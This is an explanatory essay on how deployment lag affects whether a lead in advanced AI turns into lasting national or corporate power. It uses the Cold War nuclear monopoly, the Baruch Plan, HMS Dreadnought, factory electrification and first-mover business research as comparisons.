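# Deployment lag and the durability of a first mover's advantage in advanced AI

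## Which delays and which leads are in question?

Deployment lag is the time between when an artificial intelligence (AI) system can first do something in a laboratory and when people use it for that purpose on a large scale. It matters for competition between countries and between companies because a rival can use the delay to catch up. Suppose a developer has a system that could transform industry and is six months ahead of its nearest rival, but factories, offices and power grids need five years to change over. If the rival keeps pace, it will have an equally capable system when only a tenth of those five years has passed and the leader has transformed very little. On this reading, the first mover's advantage is a six-month head start on deployment.

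Even with the same numbers, the rival may never make up those six months if early use of the system speeds up later growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this could happen. Once AI and robots can do the work, a country can invest its output in more labour, the extra labour produces more output, and the growth rate rises. The larger of two economies then pulls away, whereas their ratio would stay constant if both grew at the same ordinary exponential rate.

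Under Forethought's growth equation, a fixed delay becomes a widening gap in output, because output approaches infinity at a finite future date. If the follower stays exactly six months behind the leader on the same curve, the leader produces 1.1 times as much as the follower when it is 60 months from that date, twice as much at six months, and seven times as much at one month. No real economy could follow the curve to its end. The calculation also assumes that no know-how passes from leader to follower, and Forethought regards such copying as the most convincing objection to the argument.

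### What the delay consists of

Deployment lag has three parts. Release lag is the time during which a developer has a model that outsiders do not. Adoption lag is the time users need to reorganise their work around a technology they can already buy. For example, an office that installs new accounting software in January may keep using its old spreadsheets until it rewrites its procedures in the summer. Build-out lag is the time it takes to build the chips, data centres, power supply and machines that large-scale use requires.

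These delays overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. A company can start building a data centre while its model is still secret, and its future customers can start retraining staff using an older model.

These delays also leave a rival in different positions. During release lag, outsiders cannot test the model and may not know it exists, which makes it hard to copy and hard to negotiate about. Release makes copying easier because, as Forethought points out, a developer that sells access to its AI lets foreign buyers train their own models on its outputs. Adoption lag gives a follower time to study a technology already on the market, and the follower's own firms can meanwhile reorganise around a slightly weaker model. Build-out lag favours whoever builds fastest, which may not be the country with the best laboratory. It is also the easiest delay for outsiders to observe, since large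 construction sites are difficult to hide.

Diffusion here means the spread of know-how from leader to follower, and adoption means the spread of AI into everyday use. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters because fast diffusion helps the follower, while fast adoption helps whichever side achieves it.

### Ahead in what, and by how much?

A capability lead is a lead at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached at a given time. The leader does not necessarily use AI most or own the machines to run it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, therefore tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how far each has worked it into production, and how much physical capacity each has for running it.

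A country can lead in one respect and trail in another. One country may have the best model while a rival has put a slightly older one into twice as many factories. A third may have eager firms and good models but be limited by too few chips, because inference compute, the capacity that runs finished models, determines how many copies can work at once. A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, concludes that a follower can close the capability gap through clever engineering and still face gaps in deployment and infrastructure. In the opening example, the rival that catches up after six months closes only the capability gap, since the leader has still had half a year more of use and construction.

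A capability lead is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why the two can differ widely. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, and the copying slows as the gap narrows because less remains to copy.

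Suppose a follower trails the leader by 100 points, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and copies 13.2 percent of the remaining gap each month. It starts out gaining 16.6 points a month. At that speed it would cover 100 points in six months, so the leader is six months ahead. But if the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because copying adds less as the gap shrinks. After the first six months, it still has about 31 points to go. If *G* is the initial gap, *a* the follower's own research per month and *δ* the share of the gap it copies per month, then the lead is *G*/(*a* + *δG*) and the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*.

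Gan takes the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as assumptions. Catch-up time can also be shorter than the follower's initial lag. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader but leaves it six months behind, catch-up time falls to 4.4 months. The follower then repeats the leader's earlier progress with more computing power than the leader had at the time.

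This changes the opening example slightly, because a rival that keeps pace reaches today's frontier in six months only if the leader keeps advancing and its know-how keeps leaking out. If the leader stopped at today's frontier and put all its effort into using what it has, the rival would arrive after twelve months on Gan's numbers, which is still only a fifth of the way through the five years.

### When a head start becomes lasting power

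A first mover's advantage is the benefit of being first. Writers disagree on whether the phrase implies that the benefit lasts. Sytsma uses it for an initial, time-limited lead in capability, deployment or infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, describe a race in which states expect the winner's first-mover advantage to be "overwhelming and enduring". It is safer to use the phrase for any benefit of being first, adding "temporary" or "lasting" where the duration matters.

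Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, coined a much stronger term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the actor could do, so a country might hold such an advantage and decline to use it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. A state that can devastate its rivals but cannot stop them from striking back does not meet Bostrom's definition.

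People disagree about how long a lead would have to be. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and six months would count for 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress. (Kokotajlo's figure was 15 to 150 years, which requires a pace three times his starting assumption.) He called this an argument by analogy and later revised it, though his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* still found a reasonable chance of a decisive strategic advantage.

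The analogy is weak on deployment lag. A navy thirty years ahead had thirty years' worth of better ships, but if laboratories speed up a hundredfold and shipyards do not, a leader six months ahead has decades of extra knowledge and only six months of extra construction. Kokotajlo's conversion holds only to the extent that building and use speed up along with research, or that knowledge alone confers power.

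Sytsma's own term, decisive economic advantage, describes a state of competition in which the leader's gains in productivity and income produce further gains. The gap widens until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance within a strategically useful time, unless some large outside shock intervenes. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing rather than on a required length of lead, so it covers a modest lead that has begun to compound but not a huge one that is shrinking. Sytsma assumes for this purpose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all or nearly all the work that people can do, fully replaces human labour in production. He also separates the capacity to dominate from any political wish to do so.

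A country consolidates power when it turns a lead that others could still erase into a position they can no longer challenge. The most complete form is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. Forethought describes another route, in which a country or bloc that already produces more than half of the world's output withholds its technology and outgrows everyone else without attacking anybody.

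A company starts from a weaker position because it has no army or territory and depends on a government that could shut it down. It would have to turn a temporary monopoly on the best AI into factories and machines before a competitor caught up, while fending off regulators and antitrust suits. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. To pass that total in nine months, a company with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery would need to double it every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that such machinery would double once a year just after AGI, so nine doublings would take nine years. A later note in the essay allows for faster doubling if AI research has by then been automated and AI has advanced far past AGI. Forethought considers the company scenario "plausible" but unlikely.

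### Three durations and their order

The outcome depends on how three lengths of time compare: how long the leader takes to turn a capability into lasting power, how long the follower takes to catch up, and how long the rivals take to agree on limits and a way for each to check that the other complies. The table gives two made-up cases, with time measured from when the leader reaches the capability.

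| | Slow conversion | Fast conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's time from capability to lasting power | 60 months | 9 months |
| Follower's catch-up time | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time the rivals need to agree | 24 months | 24 months |

With slow conversion, the follower has the same capability by month 12, when the leader is still four years short of lasting power. Neither side can dictate terms, and each has reason to fear what the other might do with the remaining time. They reach an agreement in month 24, three years before either could have had enough power to ignore it.

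With fast conversion, the leader is secure in month 9. The follower is still three months from matching the leader's capability, which will no longer help it, and the diplomats have had less than half the time they needed. The follower and the diplomats move at the same speed in both cases.

A delay between these extremes can produce a closer race instead of a settlement. If the leader needs 18 months instead of 9 or 60, the follower catches up in time but the agreement comes too late, so two equally capable rivals compete for the last six months with no limits in force.

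The three durations affect one another. Rivals can open talks before the leader has the capability. If the parties had already negotiated for twenty months, they could sign in month 4 in the fast case, but the leader would have to want an agreement that it could do without five months later. Early use may also shorten the leader's remaining path. If each year of deployment makes the next one more productive, a plan that looks like 60 months at the outset may take 40, and reaching parity in month 12 helps the follower less than it appears to. The 60-month figure also applies only if lasting power requires a transformed industry. A leader that could disable its rivals' weapons by cyberattack would need far less time, even if industry had not changed.

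## How long did leaders keep their lead in earlier technologies?

During the Cold War, when the United States or the Soviet Union developed a major weapons or space technology, the other usually matched it within five years, and sometimes within weeks. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six of these races and estimates the first country's lead in months.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
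|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

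Bostrom infers that the leader in a strategically important project typically has a lead of a few months to a few years. He compares this lead with the length of a "takeoff", his word for the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader with a typical head start finishes before anyone else begins, whereas several projects would go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time.

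The gaps between leaders and followers used to be far longer. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten the gaps further, though he doubts they will vanish. A rival that has chosen the wrong method may need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything the leader does.

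Six cases are limited evidence, and the gaps depend on how success is defined, as Bostrom concedes in a note. He counts 36 months for the fusion bomb, ending with the Soviet test of 1955, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some fusion in it in 1953, nine months after the American test. For intercontinental missiles, the definition also determines which country led. The United States put one into service first, but the Soviet Union had flown one successfully in August 1957, fifteen months before an American missile covered its full range.

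The six cases are also not independent, because the same two countries competed in all of them and four grew out of the same rocket programmes. A country that did well in one was therefore likely to do well in the next.

The list also includes only races that the runner-up finished. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union never did. The American F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter followed in 2017. Adding those two cases would extend the range from "a few years" to "decades or never". Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that many important technologies had no real race. In its example, Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Bostrom's table therefore shows that determined rivals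 of similar scientific strength can follow each other within five years, but not how often they do.

Four of the gaps run from the leader's first success to the follower's, and the two for missiles run from when one country put its missile into service to when the other did. None of the six covers what the leader managed to do with the technology in between, which is best documented for the atomic bomb.

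### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For most of the four years of its monopoly, the United States had very few weapons. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building American nuclear weapons, published the numbers in 1993. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled for a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers throughout.

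| Year | Bombs built (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |

The department's series is more reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) treats the 1993 release as the official record, and the entries add up after subtracting the nine bombs that the military retired in 1948 and 1949. On either count, the United States built most of the stockpile late in this period. By the official figures, it built 179 bombs in these five years, 166 of them in the last two.

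Plutonium was the main shortage. The three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced it slowly, and in 1946 the operators shut one reactor down to preserve it, because radiation was making its graphite swell. Many scientists left the Los Alamos laboratory after the war. David Alan Rosenberg, a historian of nuclear planning, recounts in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a bomb, and that as late as 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry one.

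Better bomb design then achieved much of what more reactors might have. By the end of 1947 engineers were stockpiling cores that used enriched uranium, which was cheaper and more plentiful than plutonium. They also learned to leave a gap around the core so that the surrounding metal gathered speed before striking it. This raised the yield from the same amount of material by 75 percent. Tests in April and May 1948 confirmed that both changes worked. Production of the Mark 4, the first bomb designed for mass manufacture, began in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

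So the leader took about as long to build up its arsenal as the follower took to catch up. This matters for Bostrom's suggestion that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, during its nuclear monopoly and for some time after. He writes that the country could have used this advantage to become a singleton, either by building up its arsenal and threatening to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, or by trading the bomb for a strong world government with a nuclear monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or launching a first strike. But the United States had only thirteen bombs at the end of 1947, which were unlikely to defeat a great power the size of the Soviet Union, and the threat became more credible just as the monopoly was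 running out.

While it lasted, the lead let the United States send most of its soldiers home even though Soviet armies stayed in central Europe, and American officials regarded the bomb as their substitute for those troops. It is impossible to tell whether the lead prevented an invasion, since nobody has shown that Stalin intended one. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or Stalin from blockading West Berlin that June. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

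The American lead in number of nuclear weapons lasted many years longer than the lead in know-how. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament coalition that uses the higher series for the early American figures, lists 235 American bombs and one Soviet bomb in 1949, and 369 and five in 1950. In 1953 the Soviet Union had 120, roughly the American total in 1948, which put it five years behind. Its 1,605 warheads in 1960 matched the American level of seven years earlier, and its 6,129 in 1965 put it more than eight years behind. The American lead therefore grew when measured in years, while the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 74 to 1 in 1950 to about 5 to 1 in 1965.

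Those extra warheads were less and less useful, because a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from being able to do it five times over. The Soviet Union needed far fewer than 6,129 warheads to deter an attack. A lead in AI infrastructure could be different, because more inference compute does more work, and a second thousand data centres may be nearly as useful as the first.

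### What the spies saved

The Soviet programme had excellent sources. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The US government also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, in August 1945. The explosions over Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already settled the most expensive question, whether such a weapon would work.

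The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so spying saved it about two years. Spying could not save more because the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and its engineers still had to find mines, build reactors and build a plant to separate the plutonium. Their first production reactor did not start up until 1948, three years after Fuchs had handed over the bomb's design.

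Kokotajlo uses this case to argue that a leading AI project could stay ahead despite leaks, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still took four more years. The argument is only partly convincing, because the Soviets spent much of that time on mines and reactors, which spies could not steal. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file, and Bostrom remarks that such a system could be especially easy to steal. The thief could skip the research and the training run but would still need enough chips to run many copies. Theft would therefore shrink the leader's advantage in capability much more than its advantage in infrastructure.

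### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The American nuclear monopoly also did not lead to a treaty, although the United States offered one within a year of Hiroshima. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. Because countries would have no such plants of their own, the plan relied less on inspection. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, added punishments for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and presented the plan on June 14, 1946.

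Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb first and only then discuss how to verify compliance. He also refused to give up the veto, which mattered more to Moscow than to Washington because most UN members sided with the Americans. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position during the next six months.

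The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of steps because whichever side moved first would be exposed if the deal broke down halfway. Under Baruch's stages, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and halted its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the process had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its weapons and experience, and the Soviet Union would have had neither. Under Gromyko's version, the United States would have scrapped its bombs with no way to know what Soviet laboratories were doing. American officials believed the bomb was deterring a much larger Soviet army and would not give it up on those terms.

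Historians differ somewhat on whether a better offer could have succeeded. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Stalin would accept no plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly, and that he made a counter-demand he knew Washington would refuse. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. This evidence suggests that softer terms on the veto would not have been enough.

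The UN's atomic commission approved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy on December 31, 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan had failed by early 1947. The negotiators still had time, since the first Soviet test was more than two and a half years away, but the Soviet Union's expectation that it would catch up hurt their efforts. A country that expects to have its own bomb in a few years will judge a treaty against the position it expects to hold then, so terms that seem generous given its current weakness may look poor. The United States, meanwhile, was in no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb.

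### HMS Dreadnought and the race that started again

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on earlier battleships, and turbines that made it about three knots faster. Kokotajlo lists it among the ships that made whole fleets obsolete, loosely meaning that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. This overstates Dreadnought's advantage, but no navy wanted to fight it with the older type.

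Britain had the most to lose from Dreadnought because it had more of the older battleships than any other navy. By building the new class of ship first, it gave up a large lead in the old class for a small lead in the new one. Admiral John Fisher, who drove the project, reasoned that other countries would soon build such ships anyway. He had grounds to think so, since the American Congress had authorised two ships with heavy guns of a single calibre seven months before work on Dreadnought began.

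Germany began building dreadnoughts as soon as it had redesigned its ships. Its first, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Britain's first. By then Britain had four dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers, which were as heavily gunned but faster and less armoured. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the bigger ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and did not finish until the summer of 1914. Britain responded to the German programme by ordering eight large ships in a single year, and still had the bigger fleet when war broke out.

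Britain kept its lead for eight years by outspending Germany year after year. The original invention accounted for less than three of those years. A leader in AI could also have to outspend its rival to stay ahead if a new method makes its older data centres or models much less valuable. The rival would have less to write off and could start again from nearly the same position.

### The inventor and the main beneficiary

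Germany could copy Dreadnought because it had the money, the shipyards and a navy already built around battleships, so it only had to do a familiar thing on a larger scale. In the theory Horowitz (2010) sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state adopting a military innovation needs the funds to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. (What Horowitz calls diffusion is mostly adoption in the terms used here.) The theory holds that the more an innovation costs and the more organisational change it requires, the more slowly it spreads and the longer the states that adopt it early stay ahead.

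The aircraft carrier shows how organisation can affect a first mover's lead. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it had just put all its military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain control of carrier aviation until 1939. American and Japanese admirals spent those two decades working out how to fight with carriers as the centre of a fleet, and Britain entered the Second World War behind both countries in carrier warfare.

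Horowitz regards old, successful organisations with a narrow idea of their main task as especially slow to change. If he is right, a leading military may adopt AI later than a weaker one because it has more to protect. A weakness of the theory is that organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance, so analysts may decide only in hindsight that the losers lacked it. Horowitz tries to limit this problem by using signs that can be checked beforehand, such as an organisation's age and how much it spends on experiments. Even those signs don't settle how long a lead in AI would last, because that also depends on how militaries use it. A drone with better software fits into an existing unit, so on his reasoning rivals would soon have it too. Letting software plan an entire campaign would require armies to rethink who gives orders, and a head start there could last.

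In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the big economic gains come from general-purpose technologies, which are useful in nearly every sector, and that they go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, Ding disputes the view that countries rise by dominating a few new industries. In that view, the first mover earns exceptional profits while an industry is young and uses them to build power.

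Ding's best case is the late nineteenth century, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy even though Germany dominated the most advanced industry of the time, synthetic dyes and other chemicals, and made most of the world's supply. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which manufacturers applied to products from sewing machines to bicycles, and to colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A few brilliant chemists could give a country the lead in dyes, but reorganising thousands of workshops required many people of moderate skill. Ding reads Japan's challenge in the 1980s in the same way, with Japanese firms leading in consumer electronics and memory chips while American firms of all kinds made wider use of computers.

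Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and the United States' huge internal market, its coal and oil, and two wars that ruined its competitors could explain the American rise without it. Ding's cases also unfolded slowly. Electrification, for example, took decades to change factories, which gave countries ample time to learn an invention they had not made. If AI spread through an economy in three years, or if a leader refused to sell it, the inventor would be much more likely to be the main beneficiary as well. Britain was both the inventor and the main beneficiary for a time, and its share of world output grew for several decades after it industrialised.

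Still, Ding's argument shows how easily a country could misjudge the AI contest by counting only the best models, which are the equivalent of dye patents. In 2024 he thought the United States was better placed than China, chiefly because it could train AI engineers and spread them across more of its economy. He gave much less weight to which laboratory was ahead.

### How companies keep or lose a head start

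Economists have studied what lets a pioneering company keep earning more than its imitators. The standard account is *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), in which the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identify three mechanisms that favour the pioneer. Each has some counterpart in AI.

A pioneer's costs fall as it learns from production, so a newcomer starts with higher costs and may never sell enough to bring them down. AI developers similarly learn where a model fails and how to run it more cheaply by serving millions of users. The advantage lasts only as long as the lessons stay inside the firm. The economist Edwin Mansfield questioned 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals typically knew how a new product or process worked within about a year. AI researchers change employers and publish papers, and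 competitors can study the output of any model on sale, so there is little reason to expect AI know-how to stay secret for longer. A company that used AI to do most of its research might be an exception, because fewer people would need to know the findings.

Pioneers can also take scarce assets, such as the best ore deposits, shop sites or specialists, before others see their value. Of the mechanisms discussed here, this one has the closest counterpart in AI. Chip factories and power connections take years to expand, so a company that reserves most of the available capacity makes its competitors wait, even if their models are as good. This advantage shrinks as suppliers expand. A late buyer may do better, because it gets a newer generation of chips for the same money. Germany similarly began its dreadnought fleet without a large stock of older ships to replace.

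The third mechanism is switching costs. Customers who have learned one system, signed a contract or found a product that works will not switch for a small improvement. In AI, switching costs depend on how deeply the customer has built the model into its work. A programmer who sends questions to one model can often send them to another by changing a few lines of code. A hospital that has connected a model to its records, checked it with its lawyers and retrained its nurses would have to repeat a year's work. The reorganisation that makes adoption slow also makes it hard to undo, so a long adoption lag can protect whichever supplier got in early. A government that ran its tax office or power grid on foreign AI would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

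Followers, however, save money by letting the pioneer pay for research, for mistakes and for persuading the public that the product is worth having. They can also wait to see which design wins, and they may gain from a change in technology that the pioneer resists to protect its existing business. In AI, the saving on research is probably the largest, since every competitor can learn from a demonstration which line of research is worth funding, as other countries learned from Hiroshima that the atomic bomb was.

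*Pioneer Advantage* (Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, 1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through old newspapers and trade journals. It found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10 percent. Earlier surveys had made pioneers look far more successful, partly because they covered only surviving companies, some of which called themselves pioneers after the real ones had gone. The firms that led the market early in its growth did much better than the pioneers, and had entered an average of 13 years after them.

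In *First-Mover (Dis)advantages* (1998), Lieberman and Montgomery put more weight than in their earlier work on the resources a company starts with. A firm with outstanding researchers benefits from going first, while one with strong factories or a large sales force can wait and then overtake. A simple comparison of early and late entrants therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of differences between the companies. Any forecast about AI has the same problem, because the developers with the earliest models also tend to have the most money and chips. A slower company that already supplies software to a large share of the world's offices may not need to be first.

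## How fast does AI spread through offices, factories and logistics?

A head start in AI is worth more the sooner people put AI to work, and by the summer of 2026 most American firms were not yet using it. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, about 18 percent said yes in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026. Businesses were also slow to adopt earlier technologies that were plainly better than what they had. Of these, economists have studied the electric motor most closely.

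### Why factories took decades to electrify

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 (David 1990) and took roughly two more decades to reach half. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) puts their share at about 78 percent in 1929, some 45 years after the first factory installed one.

A steam engine had determined the shape of the whole factory because it turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and every machine had to stand where a belt from the shaft could reach it. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this layout. In this system, called "group drive", each motor turned one section of shaft and the machines attached to it, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

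The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order that materials passed through the plant. The building could be lighter because it no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Owners could also stop one department without stopping the rest.

Few owners wanted to replace a working steam-powered plant with one designed for unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, because doing so did not pay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to this. Electricity from regional utilities then became much cheaper after 1914–17, and the end of mass immigration from Europe left industrial workers' hourly wages 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Firms that built new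 plants in the boom of the 1920s designed them around unit drive. Managers also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid workers, who now had more freedom in how they did the job, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

For about three decades, American factories had increased their output per unit of labour and capital by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate rose to more than 5 percent, with faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute this partly to the electric motor and partly to more expensive labour, which pushed firms in the same direction at the same time. Their account suggests that AI adoption could also stay slow for years and then accelerate for reasons that have little to do with the technology, such as a labour shortage or a construction boom.

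### What a firm has to change

An insurer that wants AI to settle claims faces much the same problem as the factory owner. It can give its staff a chatbot next week, much as the factory owner could bolt a motor onto the old shaft. But before the system can settle claims by itself, the insurer has to connect it to customer records, which may be spread across several old databases and covered by privacy rules that limit who can read them. Some of the knowledge the system needs isn't in any public text. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* cites trade secrets as data that AI developers cannot get for training, so a model's training data may cover insurance in great detail but include nothing about how this insurer handles a flooded basement.

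The insurer then has to redesign the process. If five people handle a claim in turn and AI does the work of the second and fourth, the claim still has to wait for the other three. Managers need to decide which claims the system may pay without human approval, who hears appeals and what the five people will do instead. Lawyers want to know who is liable for a wrongful refusal, and a regulator may demand an explanation for each refusal.

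Errors make deployment harder because they accumulate over a long task. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed 82 percent of the time. Until the system is very reliable, a firm must pay people to check its work and train them to know what to look for.

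Fast progress in AI can be a reason to delay adopting it. An insurer that spends a million dollars working around one model's weaknesses may find that next year's model doesn't have them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) notes that some firms prefer to delay investment for this reason, and that small firms may lack the money to invest at all. It also reports a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 European firms. The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to wider use, followed by difficulty making AI work with their existing systems.

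### The productivity J-curve

Spending on redesign and training also distorts the statistics by which outsiders judge whether a technology is paying off. Statisticians usually split economic growth as follows:

growth in output = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + growth in productivity

Economists calculate productivity as whatever remains after they account for the quantities they can observe. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this calculation goes wrong when firms are building assets that the accounts leave out.

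Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm assigns ten of them to spend a year reorganising the work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although those ten people may have created a better process worth $1 million. The next year all 100 work in production and output reaches $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, but part of that rise is a return on the earlier investment. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips below zero and then rises above it, like the letter J.

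Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from companies' stock market values. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute the other $2 million to training, new processes and the cost of fitting the computers in. After adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanies research, software and hardware, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level in 2004 and 15.9 percent above in 2017. The effect of AI was small at that time but growing.

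The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. That is a strong assumption during an AI boom, because the calculation would count any overvaluation as useful hidden capital. The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret early on, because firms could be investing heavily in reorganisation or finding little use for AI. A government that used productivity statistics to judge a rival's progress with AI could therefore learn of a successful reorganisation years late.

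### How long countries have taken

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated how long after a technology's invention each country began to use it. The average lag was 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

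These averages are a weak guide to how fast AI will spread. They include poor countries and steam-age inventions, and Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster. They also measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and for AI that wait was very short because, in most of the world, anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT soon after its release.

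The main remaining difference between countries is how much people use a technology once they have it, and this difference has been large and persistent. The update found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries had closed such gaps by an average of 4 percent a year. At that rate, a gap halves in about 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

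### Would the same limits bind advanced AI?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a system that met some agreed definition of AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy. Developers would still need to build useful products, firms to train people and reorganise, and legislators to settle the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers.

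*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation to the World Bank, divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: a new method, a product built on it, early use by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Different limits slow each stage. A better model removes only the limits that come from the model itself, and in Narayanan's view many of the important ones have other sources. For example, a better-designed model would still need permission to run medical trials on people. AI also tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow parts still depend on a regulator or a committee.

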